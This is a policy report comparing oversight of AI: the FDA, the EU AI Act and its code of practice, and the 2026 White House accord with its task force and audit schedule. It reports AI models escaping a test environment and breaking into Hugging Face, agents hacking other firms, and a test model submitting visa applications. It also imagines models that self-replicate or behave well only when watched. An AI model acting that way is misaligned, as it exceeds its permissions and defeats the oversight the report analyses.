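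Defenders of the FDA's approach can reply that its enforcement works because its mandate is narrow. Each device has a defined use, so the agency can demand a specific test and refuse a product that fails, and the refusal is easier to defend in court. An agency told to make all AI safe would have to judge legal advice, computer code and poetry, and companies could dispute every standard it chose. Rost, who rates the FDA far above voluntary commitments on accountability, observes that most of the AI devices the agency has authorised are narrow systems that its reviewers can still assess.

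But an agency can have a narrow mandate that isn't tied to one field of use. It could, for example, examine only whether the most capable models can copy themselves or resist being shut down. Its inspectors would have a harder task than the FDA's, because a doctor can usually establish whether a wrist is broken, while Anthropic's own staff struggled to tell whether their models had crossed a dangerous threshold.

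## The EU's expert group on AI and the law that followed

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has no authority over a general-purpose model that nobody sells for medical use. In the European Union (EU), the AI Act of 2024 covers both particular uses of AI and the most capable general-purpose models. The Act grew partly out of advice. In 2018 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws and enforces some of them, asked a group of experts to write non-binding ethics guidelines.

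### Fifty-two advisers

The European Commission first planned a group of up to 30 people and said in its call for members that the group's work would not commit it to any specific follow-up. The Commission says nearly 500 people applied. It chose 52 for the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence.

Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, counted 23 members from companies such as Google, IBM and Airbus. With three more from lobbying associations, industry had exactly half the seats. Only four members were experts in ethics. The chairman sat on the supervisory board of the software company SAP, which was also represented by an employee in the group and a lobbying association. Ursula Pachl, who represented European consumer organisations, thought industry had too much weight and found it remarkable that the group had no academic expert on data protection.

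Breton (2022), then the commissioner responsible, later defended the Commission's choices in a reply to the European Parliament. He wrote that members needed proven competence in AI, and that people who applied in a personal capacity had to be free of conflicts of interest. That condition doesn't address Pachl's complaint, which was about members who openly represented companies. By the end, 23 of the group's 50 members still came from industry.

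### Ten requirements become seven

The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) listed ten requirements for AI systems. The draft drew over 500 comments, according to the European Commission's *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018). The final version, which the group published on 8 April 2019, had seven requirements: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability. The group shortened the list mostly by merging related items, such as robustness and safety, and added well-being.

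Klöver and Fanta found the guidelines much more concrete than earlier codes. Under the guidelines, for example, developers should assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they build it. People should also be able to demand an explanation when AI has a decisive impact on their lives, such as when a bank's software turns down a loan. The guidelines left unclear how a bank could explain a system that its engineers did not fully understand.

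### What happened to the red lines

The group had asked Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to define uses of AI that Europe should never allow. Their candidates included researching autonomous weapons, scoring citizens, automatically identifying people by their faces, and using AI systems that hide that they are AI.

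A leaked early draft had a "Red Lines" section with examples of AI uses that "should not happen on EU-territory", according to the law firm Freshfields. In the draft the group published in December 2018, the section covered "critical concerns" instead, and the group admitted that it had not agreed on how serious they were. The group had therefore made its most important retreat before the public could comment. The final text retreated a little further. Klöver and Fanta report that it contains neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable", and that it asks developers to weigh and document tensions between principles. Pachl said that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, who headed the technology lobby group Digitaleurope, had pushed to remove the term. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment.

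The December draft still included longer-term concerns. The law firm Faegre Drinker lists the draft's examples: artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents, and artificial general intelligence that repeatedly improves itself without supervision. The final guidelines mention such systems only in a footnote, which adds that many members considered them unrealistic.

Industry does not seem to have been the main cause of this second change. Klöver and Fanta report that two academics, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, threatened to leave the group if the passage stayed. (Floridi had also agreed to join Google's short-lived advisory council.) Metzinger called the scenarios very unlikely but thought the group should not ignore them. He had the better argument, since a list of concerns can include an unlikely catastrophe without predicting it. The group, like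 US officials in 2016, treated uncertainty about timing as a reason to say almost nothing.

### Metzinger's charge of ethics washing

Metzinger publicly expressed his disappointment as soon as the guidelines came out, and accused companies of ethics washing. He argued that the longer an ethical debate delays new laws, the longer a company can keep a business model those laws might disrupt. He counted corporate AI principles and a Facebook-funded ethics institute in Munich as examples, and thought governments sometimes did the same by appointing commissions.

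In a newspaper article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, Metzinger called the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague", yet also the best in the world on the subject. Häggström (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, agreed with both judgements of the guidelines. He had helped Metzinger write passages for them that the group did not adopt. Metzinger also rejected the idea of "trustworthy AI", arguing that only people can deserve trust and that reliable AI will make a dishonest company more effective at behaving badly.

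There is some evidence of delay. The experts were also supposed to recommend legislation, but in November 2018 they suspended that discussion because they feared missing the deadline for the guidelines. Klöver and Fanta note that this suited Digitaleurope, which saw little need for stricter laws. This does not prove that anyone planned the delay, since a group of 52 people with a tight deadline could easily have fallen behind anyway.

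The group had already answered the charge of ethics washing in its guidelines, which it described as neither a substitute for regulation nor an attempt to deter it. As van Maanen (2022) explains in *AI Ethics, Ethics Washing, and the Need to Politicize Data Ethics*, some scholars also warn against letting the charge discredit ethics as a whole. An ethical argument can be correct even if a company misuses it.

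Later legislation addressed much of this criticism. Metzinger had written in 2019 that, realistically, only the next Commission could draw convincing red lines. That Commission proposed a binding law, the AI Act, two years later, and three of his four candidate red lines are now partly in it. The Act bans social scoring and, with exceptions such as searches for missing children, police use of live facial recognition in public places. Since 2 August 2026 it has also required chatbots to tell people that they are talking to a machine. It does not cover autonomous weapons because it excludes military uses. Nobody knows whether firmer guidelines would have produced the same bans sooner.

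### From guidelines to the AI Act

In June 2019 the experts published 33 policy recommendations. They favoured risk-based governance and a full survey of the EU laws that already applied to AI, according to Agence Europe's *Expert group makes specific recommendations for ethical artificial intelligence*. They also began testing a self-assessment list that turned the seven requirements into questions, and released the finished version in July 2020. Developers answer questions such as whether a person can stop the system safely, and nobody checks their answers.

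The Commission followed this advice only in part. In February 2020 it published a White Paper, a discussion document about possible laws. Two ethicists from the group complained in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, an article in Tagesspiegel Background, that the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts. The Commission formally proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. Its preamble cites the 2019 guidelines, and most of the seven requirements have a counterpart among its duties for "high-risk" systems.

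| Requirement of 2019 | Duty for high-risk systems in the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | A person must be able to understand, override and stop the system |
| Technical robustness and safety | Risk management, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
| Privacy and data governance | Suitable training data; other laws cover most of privacy |
| Transparency | Automatic logs, technical documents and instructions for users |
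| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Checks for bias in data, and accessibility |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Mostly voluntary codes |
| Accountability | Quality management, a check before sale, and penalties |

The requirements that became law are mainly those an inspector can look for in a file or a product. Well-being is much harder to inspect, and lawmakers left most of it to voluntary codes.

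### High-risk uses, sector by sector

AI can become high-risk under the Act in two ways. The first is by being part of a product that already needs an outside safety check under EU law, such as a lift or a medical device. The wrist X-ray software in the earlier example would normally qualify, and the body that checks it as a medical device would also check whether it meets the Act's AI duties.

The EU's AI Act can class a system as high-risk if its use is on a list covering eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The list includes software that ranks job applicants. The maker of such software must test the training data for bias, keep technical records, design the product so that a recruiter can overrule it, and register it in an EU database. For most listed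 uses, the maker does the required pre-sale check itself. A tool that performs only a narrow preparatory task, such as sorting applications by date, can be exempt from the high-risk rules.

The EU's law is sector regulation with a common set of duties. The EU made its requirements legally binding and attached fines, whereas Britain asked its regulators to apply five shared principles without giving them new powers. National authorities still do most of the enforcing in the EU, and many were not ready. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission who their single point of contact was, according to Yicai, a Chinese financial news outlet.

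The high-risk duties have also been delayed. They were due to apply to the listed uses from August 2026 and to AI inside regulated products from August 2027, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, has moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The Commission had proposed a delay partly because the technical standards companies would use to comply were not finished. The delay gives businesses time to prepare, but job applicants rejected by a biased hiring tool in the meantime will have to rely on older laws on discrimination and data protection.

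### Why general-purpose models came late

The Commission's 2021 proposal barely dealt with general-purpose models. It classified AI by intended purpose, as product safety law usually does, which created the same difficulty with these models that sector regulators face. A company that turned a model into a hiring tool would have been responsible for complying, even if it could neither inspect nor change the model.

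National governments had begun to discuss the draft law's gap on general-purpose AI before ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022. A week later they agreed on a negotiating position that would extend some of the duties for high-risk systems to general-purpose AI but left the details to a later decision. Then hundreds of millions of people began to use chatbots, and in June 2023 the European Parliament added specific duties for the makers of the underlying models.

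The governments of France, Germany and Italy objected that November, with the negotiations almost over, to binding rules that they feared would hurt European companies. They wanted developers to follow codes of conduct instead, at first without penalties. France's Mistral AI and Germany's Aleph Alpha had argued for lighter treatment. In December, negotiators agreed on some duties for all general-purpose models and stricter ones for the most capable. They kept codes of conduct as a way for companies to show that they meet their legal duties.

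All makers of general-purpose models must now document them, inform companies that build on them, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Makers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model belongs in this stricter class if its training used more than 10^25 operations. More models will exceed this threshold as computing gets cheaper. The experts who led the drafting of the safety rules had 5 to 15 companies in mind, and warned that hundreds of models might exceed the threshold within a few years.

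### A voluntary code with binding duties under it

The Act left the details to a code of practice. Thirteen independent experts drafted it, according to the World Internet Conference (2025), and Technology's Legal Edge (2025) reports that nearly 1,000 stakeholders, including model developers, took part. The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025, about two months late. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

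Companies may decline to sign, but they then "need to demonstrate compliance through other means", according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Companies that sign and follow the code get less paperwork and more legal certainty. The arrangement is closer to the FDA's guidance than to the White House and Seoul pledges, because a company that doesn't sign still has the legal duties.

### The safety and security chapter

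Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the text, which has ten commitments and draws on safety frameworks companies had already written. Every signatory must have such a framework and assess at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The chapter defines loss of control as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It lists self-improvement and self-replication among the possible causes, so companies now have to examine the subject that the expert group had pushed into a footnote in 2019.

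For each of the four risks, the company sets measurable capability levels, including at least one that its model has not reached, and estimates when a future model will pass the highest level reached so far. Suppose one level is a model's ability to copy itself to an outside server without help, and a new model succeeds in 2 of 100 attempts. The company must allow a safety margin, because its testers may have failed to bring out the model's full ability. If the company cannot show that the risk is acceptable, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before continuing development, release or use.

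The company still chooses the levels and decides what is acceptable, as it did under the Seoul commitments. But it must now justify the decision in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must state the conditions under which the justification would fail, and include at least five random samples of the model's behaviour from each relevant test. The AI Office sees the report without redactions, except those that national security law requires, but the public may get only a summary.

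Outside evaluators have a more secure role than in earlier pledges. A company must give independent evaluators free access to its most capable models on the market, including versions with few safeguards, unless a model is at least as safe as one already assessed. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. In METR's early review of Anthropic, by contrast, the company could have vetoed publication.

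The company must protect its models against spies among its own staff, models that try to copy themselves out of its systems, and outside criminals. The chapter describes the last group as about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. These security duties do not apply to a model less capable than one anybody can already download.

After a serious incident, the time allowed for a first report depends on the harm:

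- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying itself out;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights.

Unlike the FDA's approach, the chapter does not require a regulator to approve a model before release. The AI Office receives the report by the day of release, though it may let a company that acts in good faith send the full version up to 15 business days later. It is also less clear how far the duties apply to a model that a company uses only internally and never puts on the EU market, even though internal use could be the most dangerous stage for loss of control.

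### Who signed, and who refused

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha are also on the list, though they had earlier opposed strict rules. Eight of the 16 companies that made the Seoul commitments signed the whole code.

Elon Musk's xAI signed only the code's safety and security chapter, saying that other parts would damage innovation and that the copyright provisions went too far. Meta refused to sign any of it. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. His point about scope is arguable, because the Act does not mention evaluators' publication rights or five random samples. But Meta could have made the same objection to a regulator while complying in its own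 way, as the law now requires.

No large Chinese developer is on the list either. A Chinese company that offers a covered model in the EU has the same legal duties as Meta, though the AI Office may find it harder to inspect a company whose staff and computers are in China.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for new general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Models already on the market at that date have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can now demand documents, test models, order a company to reduce a risk and take a model off the market. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could therefore owe €1.5 billion, more than ten times the US road safety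 agency's limit for a related series of reporting violations.

An incident in July had shown why such powers might matter. OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Yicai reports that Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. OpenAI had signed the code, which calls for a report within five days of a serious cyberattack involving a model. His complaint doesn't establish whether OpenAI sent one, and the Commission could not yet have fined the company for failing to.

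The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Makers of models with systemic risk got extra questions. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to help with testing. The chairs of the safety chapter had asked for the whistleblower channel a year earlier.

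They had also asked for far more staff, 100 in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 for the Act as a whole. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The unit has to question companies that pay much higher salaries and know far more about their own models. By October the Commission faced criticism within Europe over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, promised that the EU would keep enforcing its rules and seek an international agreement despite American resistance.

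## The 2026 White House accord and its task force

The US government has relied on AI companies' cooperation. In June 2026 it invited them to submit frontier models for review before release. In September six of them signed an accord on self-governance, and a government task force later agreed dates with them. The European Commission, by contrast, has had the power since August 2026 to order a company to take a general-purpose model off the market.

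### The June order and an unpublished framework

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, as Cameron (2026) reported in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*. The review is voluntary and focuses on the models most capable of hacking. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), the order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch. If officials find during the review that a model can break into a power company's network, they can ask the developer to delay the release, but the developer can refuse.

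PPC Land, a trade news site, said the June order brought policy full circle 17 months after Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI, though with a voluntary framework in place of Biden's mandate. Even the voluntary version was contentious, and the accounting firm EY told clients that the administration had shelved an earlier draft after industry and some White House officials worried about its effect on innovation. The order formalised what some companies were already doing, since EY also noted that several leading developers had agreed in May to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed US AI Safety Institute, early access to their models.

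Officials still had to settle the details of the review. Goryachev says on a personal blog that officials finalised the framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI by early August, and that the companies helped decide which models it would cover. The White House did not publish the framework, and a coalition asked in a letter for its release.

There is a reasonable case for keeping some of it secret, since developers could train their models to pass a published list of hacking tests. That reason doesn't apply to the definition of a covered model. Without the definition, outsiders can't tell whether a company that releases a model unreviewed has broken its commitment or was never asked for a review.

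### Six companies sign

During the summer, several companies disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other firms' systems. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in mid-September, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

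On 29 September Trump had lunch with technology executives at the White House and published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Trump signed it alongside Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which both made the 2023 White House pledges, did not sign.

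The term "super intelligence" in the accord's title is misleading. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that it is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The accord covers the frontier models that companies already train and sell, and has no special provisions for systems beyond human ability.

### Four layers of checks

The accord fits on one page, plus a page of signatures. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), a news agency report, goes through it clause by clause. Companies that train and deploy frontier models are to set up "four layers of controls and audits".

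The accord's base layer is internal controls. A company must monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, both during training and after release, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It must also ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects this phrase to the summer's disclosures. Covering training is an improvement on the 2023 pledges, which dealt mostly with public releases. But the accord sets no performance standard for the controls, and *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) points out that the top laboratories already had such guardrails, which did not always work.

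Next, each company must empower an internal team to make sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and that any problems are fixed. An outside auditor or evaluator must then independently assess the same thing. Finally, an independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people running the controls, the internal team and the outside auditor or evaluator, and must also make sure that problems are fixed.

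The words "as intended" limit what the checkers have to examine. Suppose a company decides that its filters should stop 90% of requests for help with a biological weapon. The auditor tries a thousand such requests, finds that the filters stop 912, and reports that the control is operating as intended. The auditor has met the accord's requirements, even though nobody has considered whether letting 88 requests through is acceptable.

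The accord's layers resemble the way large companies check their accounts, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside audit firm and an audit committee of the board. The law requires much of this structure for companies listed on American stock exchanges, but no law requires the accord's layers. For listed companies, accounting standards also limit what counts as correct, and a public body inspects the auditors.

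The companies also agree to meet regularly to write safety standards as models improve. They accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, and commit to the steps whether or not that happens.

### What happens if a company ignores its auditor

Suppose an auditor tells the board committee in March that a company's monitoring misses a third of its models' attempts to get into outside systems, and the company plans a launch in April. The accord requires the committee to make sure the company fixes the monitoring but sets no deadline, so the company can launch first. No official has the power to stop the launch. In *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, Görgen (2026) objects that the accord provides for no public authority to receive reports or impose sanctions. The accord also includes no penalties, and its auditing clauses do not require anyone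 to publish audit findings.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might still be able to act. The accord is easier to treat as a promise to consumers than the 2023 pledges were, because it presents the four layers as a way to give customers and the public confidence in the technology. A company that advertised its compliance and had no working auditor would take a legal risk. But the FTC would have to choose to bring a case against a company whose self-policing the president has praised.

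### The argument over self-policing

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump took it as proof that a divided industry could still govern itself, and said the same day that he did not want to "stifle" the technology. David Sacks, who advises him on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

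The case for the accord is partly persuasive. Trump got Musk, Zuckerberg and Amodei, who disagree about most things in AI policy, to sign the same text within weeks of the summer's incidents, and a law would have taken far longer. Meta, which had refused to sign any of Europe's code of practice, accepted outside auditors. The accord also calls for changes in how a company is organised, which last longer than a single test. Supporters of light regulation were fairly pleased. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called the accord "in many ways a positive step" that left other questions unanswered. Amodei, who wants legislation, told reporters it was only "a start".

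The main objection to the accord is that the companies control too much of its content. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US telecommunications regulator, argues in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) that the accord leaves them free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The text supports this, since each company decides what every decisive term means, from "robust" to "as intended". This probably also explains how six rivals could agree so quickly.

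Görgen adds that self-regulation, once a bet made by companies, is now state policy. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, likewise read the accord as a sign that the United States would keep to self-regulation. If so, an accord signed by the president could do harm by making legislation look unnecessary, which is the old charge of ethics washing. The clause about future laws weakens that charge somewhat, though it doesn't commit anyone to supporting such a law.

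The officials who have to decide whether OpenAI has kept its word are also less credible because its president, Brockman, is among their side's largest donors. The Straits Times reported that he and his wife gave a combined $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump. That does not show that the money shaped the text.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On the day of the signing, Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. Five days later he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other members: FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff,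 Susie Wiles. Their job is to coordinate federal policy and consult AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure.

The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. Counted from that day, the period ends on 12 February 2027. According to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, the members also agreed to commission a report on AI risk from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology. It will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and other dual-use applications (those with both peaceful and harmful uses); and "model control and accountability". Bloomberg reported, citing a White House account, that the members did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

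Stan (2026) describes in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* how the leaders divided the work. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run a working group on the accord. Michael is to build a system for laboratories to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's safeguards. The task force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

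That week the four leaders warned companies that late notification and a failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated", but they had little means of enforcing this. The road safety agency could penalize Cruise when it filed incomplete crash reports. Neither the accord nor the account of the first meeting mentions a comparable penalty for the task force to use. Michael's system will also have the weakness that the Cruise case exposed, because officials will usually depend on the company to describe what its own model did.

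The members have considerable power in their main jobs. Ferguson's agency can sue, and the Pentagon can give or withhold large contracts. Informal pressure from them can work quickly, but it is unpredictable and does not necessarily favour safety. The government had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk for keeping its limits on military use.

### The schedule of 3 December

The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December, the task force and the six companies agreed on some for what Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, called the "four central goals" of the nonbinding accord. The White House's list, as reported by Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, appears below with the least a company could do to satisfy each entry. The list has five entries because the goal of internal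 controls has two dates. SpaceX, which owns xAI, now appears in xAI's place.

| Deadline | Commitment | The least that would satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Give the task to a team that already exists |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Sign a contract for work that starts later |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Publish a plan with distant dates |
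| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Adopt undemanding standards |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim for an independent board committee to meet and check compliance | Try to arrange the meeting |

The dates improve the accord because they give outsiders a set time to check on the companies, which a promise to have "robust" controls never did. In January anyone will be able to ask six companies who their auditor is, and a refusal to answer will be informative.

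Some companies will have to do more than others under the accord. Anthropic already publishes a safety roadmap and pays for outside reviews, and OpenAI has an internal safety group and a board committee that oversees its decisions. In 2025, xAI missed its own deadline for a safety framework by about three months. Nvidia, whose main business is chips, may have to build more of these safety structures from scratch.

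The order of the dates is odd. Companies must hire auditors a month before they need the standards those auditors would test, and board committees are supposed to review compliance when few audits could have finished. Perhaps the task force wanted quick results, and a good auditor could use January to criticise the draft standards. But the schedule sets no deadline for completing an audit, as Stan points out, so a company could meet all five commitments and still have no completed audit at the end of 2027. The commitments also remain voluntary.

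### What a useful audit would need

In January 2026, eight months before the accord, Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, and colleagues published a proposal called *Frontier AI Auditing*. They define such auditing as outside experts verifying a developer's safety and security claims and judging its systems and practices against relevant standards. The experts need deep, secure access to non-public information.

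The accord matches only part of that definition. It calls for independence and for a check on whether the controls do what the company intends, but it does not mention access or name an outside standard. Deutscher mentions one possible standard, a framework for AI safety audits that the start-up AIUC released in 2025 with input from several AI companies and more than 250 executives of large firms. An auditor could use it, or the companies could write their own at their regular meetings. Either way, the companies under audit would help write the standard, so outsiders should look closely at what it leaves out.

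Brundage and colleagues also propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, so that people can tell a thorough audit from a superficial one. An AAL-1 audit examines particular systems for a limited time and is close to the better outside evaluations that companies already commission. At each higher level, auditors see more and rely less on the company's word. At AAL-4, verification is continuous and designed to hold up even if the company is trying to deceive the auditors. They treat AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

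The level of an audit affects what it can detect. Suppose a developer claims that models under test cannot reach the internet. In a short audit, an outside team spends two weeks reading the design and trying to get a model out of a copy of the test environment. The team fails and reports that the barrier works. This is useful evidence about the copy, but it does not show that engineers use the same barrier every day, or that nobody opens a connection to save time before a launch. Auditors at the highest level would have continuous access to records that the company could not secretly alter, and could find the open connection on the day it appeared.

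The accord does not specify any of the four levels. It allows an "auditor or evaluator", so a single round of tests on one model, by a firm chosen by the company, would probably be enough. That guarantees AAL-1 at best, and possibly less, because even a limited audit requires some non-public information. Companies may buy something better. METR's work at Anthropic shows the value of doing so, since METR learned from a private report how close the company was to one of its thresholds. It also shows how much an audit depends on the client, because Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence behind METR's later study.

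A related problem is that a company that hires and pays its own auditor can replace one who is too strict, so an auditor who wants the contract renewed has a reason to be lenient. The accord partly addresses this by sending the auditor's reports to the independent board committee as well as to the executives whose launch may be at stake. This would work better if the committee also chose the auditor and had to explain publicly any decision to replace it. Illinois will require large developers to have annual outside audits from 2028, but until then the six companies can set most of these terms themselves.

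### Does the accord cover loss of control?

A company that took the accord seriously would watch for some of the warning signs. The accord requires companies to monitor alignment, including during training, before any customer has seen the model. Its clause on hacking is also relevant, because a model would probably have to break into other systems before it could escape its developer's control.

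But the text does not name loss of control as a risk, or specifically address models that copy themselves, resist being shut down or automate the research that produces their successors. Europe's safety chapter names loss of control as a risk that companies must assess, and requires them to set measurable capability levels for it. The accord has no capability thresholds, so a model can become much more powerful without its developer taking on any further duties.

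The accord's strongest requirement is that companies fix the problems they find, which works for a faulty filter. But a monitoring team might discover, halfway through training, that a model behaves well only when it appears to know it is being watched. Researchers might try several remedies and be unable to tell whether the model has changed or has become better at hiding the problem. The board committee would have to ensure that somebody fixed it, but nobody would know how. The accord does not oblige the company to stop training, withhold the model from its own staff or warn its rivals. In Seoul, all the signatories except Nvidia had at least promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks stayed above their own thresholds.

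The report from the President's science advisers could address this under "model control and accountability". The advisers could recommend a threshold at which training must pause, and an official to enforce it. The task force would then have to decide whether to ask the companies for another voluntary promise or ask Congress for a law.

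## The cases compared

Of the eight cases, only the European Union's path from expert advice to law has led to both legal penalties and a legal duty to assess loss of control.

| Case | Author | Content | Who checks | Penalty | How it can change | Long-term risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar AI Principles (2017) | Researchers and founders at an invited meeting | 23 broad principles | Nobody | None | Unchanged; newer statements ask for more | Discussed directly, with little that anyone could check |
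| Google's AI Principles (2018) | The company | Uses it would and would not build for | Its own reviewers | None of its own | The company rewrote it in 2025 | A general promise of human control |
| White House and Seoul pledges (2023–24) | Companies and governments | Red-teaming, security, reporting; later, thresholds | The companies; researchers who score public evidence | None of its own | Companies may revise their approach | Tests for self-copying; loss of control optional |
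| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) | The company | Thresholds, safeguards, risk reports | Its leadership; outside reviewers with partial access | None of its own | The company revises it often | A central subject |
| US advice and rules for cars (2016 on) | Advisers; the road safety agency | Adapt existing rules; report crashes | The agency, largely from company reports | Recalls, fines | New orders or rules | Advisers set it aside |
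| FDA and its advisers | Congress and the agency, with expert advice | Evidence before sale | Agency reviewers | Refusal, recall, seizure, fines | Slowly for rules, faster for guidance | None |
| EU expert group and AI Act (2019, 2024) | Advisers, then lawmakers | Duties for risky uses and for general-purpose models | National authorities and the AI Office | Fines, removal from the market | An amending law | Companies must assess loss of control |
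| White House accord (2026) | The president and six companies | Controls, internal team, auditor, board committee | An auditor the company hires | None | The signatories can abandon it | Monitoring of alignment, without thresholds |

Outside Europe, no case combines legal penalties with attention to long-term risk. The road safety agency and the FDA can fine a company and force a recall, but neither has a rule on loss of control over AI. Researchers and companies wrote about the subject earlier and in more detail, but their texts carry no penalties. The two are separate partly because lawmakers gave the agencies their main powers long before general-purpose models existed. That does not explain the 2026 accord, whose signatories knew of the danger but neither named it nor set a penalty.

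The checkers are less independent than their titles suggest, because almost all of them rely on what the company tells them. Cruise described its own crash, device makers report their own faults, and Anthropic decided how much of METR's evidence the public could see. But when the FDA reviews a device before sale, the maker has to produce the evidence the agency asks for, whereas a company whose product is already in use has less reason to provide evidence quickly.

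### Six criteria from political theory

In April 2026 Rost rated six arrangements for overseeing AI as strong, adequate, strained or failing on six criteria. Three of them, the FDA, the EU's AI Act and the frontier companies' voluntary commitments, are among the cases above. The others were US courts' use of software to predict reoffending, Britain's AI Security Institute, and international nuclear inspections, which some people propose as a model for AI.

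| Criterion | Question | FDA | Voluntary commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Do decisions come with public reasons that those affected could reasonably accept? | Adequate | Failing |
| Accountability | Must the overseen party reveal its conduct, defend it to an independent body and face consequences? | Strong | Failing |
| Corrigibility | Can an outside authority correct or halt the AI system? | Strong | Strained |
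| Non-domination | Can the people affected challenge a decision in practice? | Adequate | Failing |
| Subsidiarity | Does authority lie at the lowest level that can use it effectively? | Adequate | Strained |
| Resilience | Does oversight keep working when one part of it breaks? | Strained | Failing |

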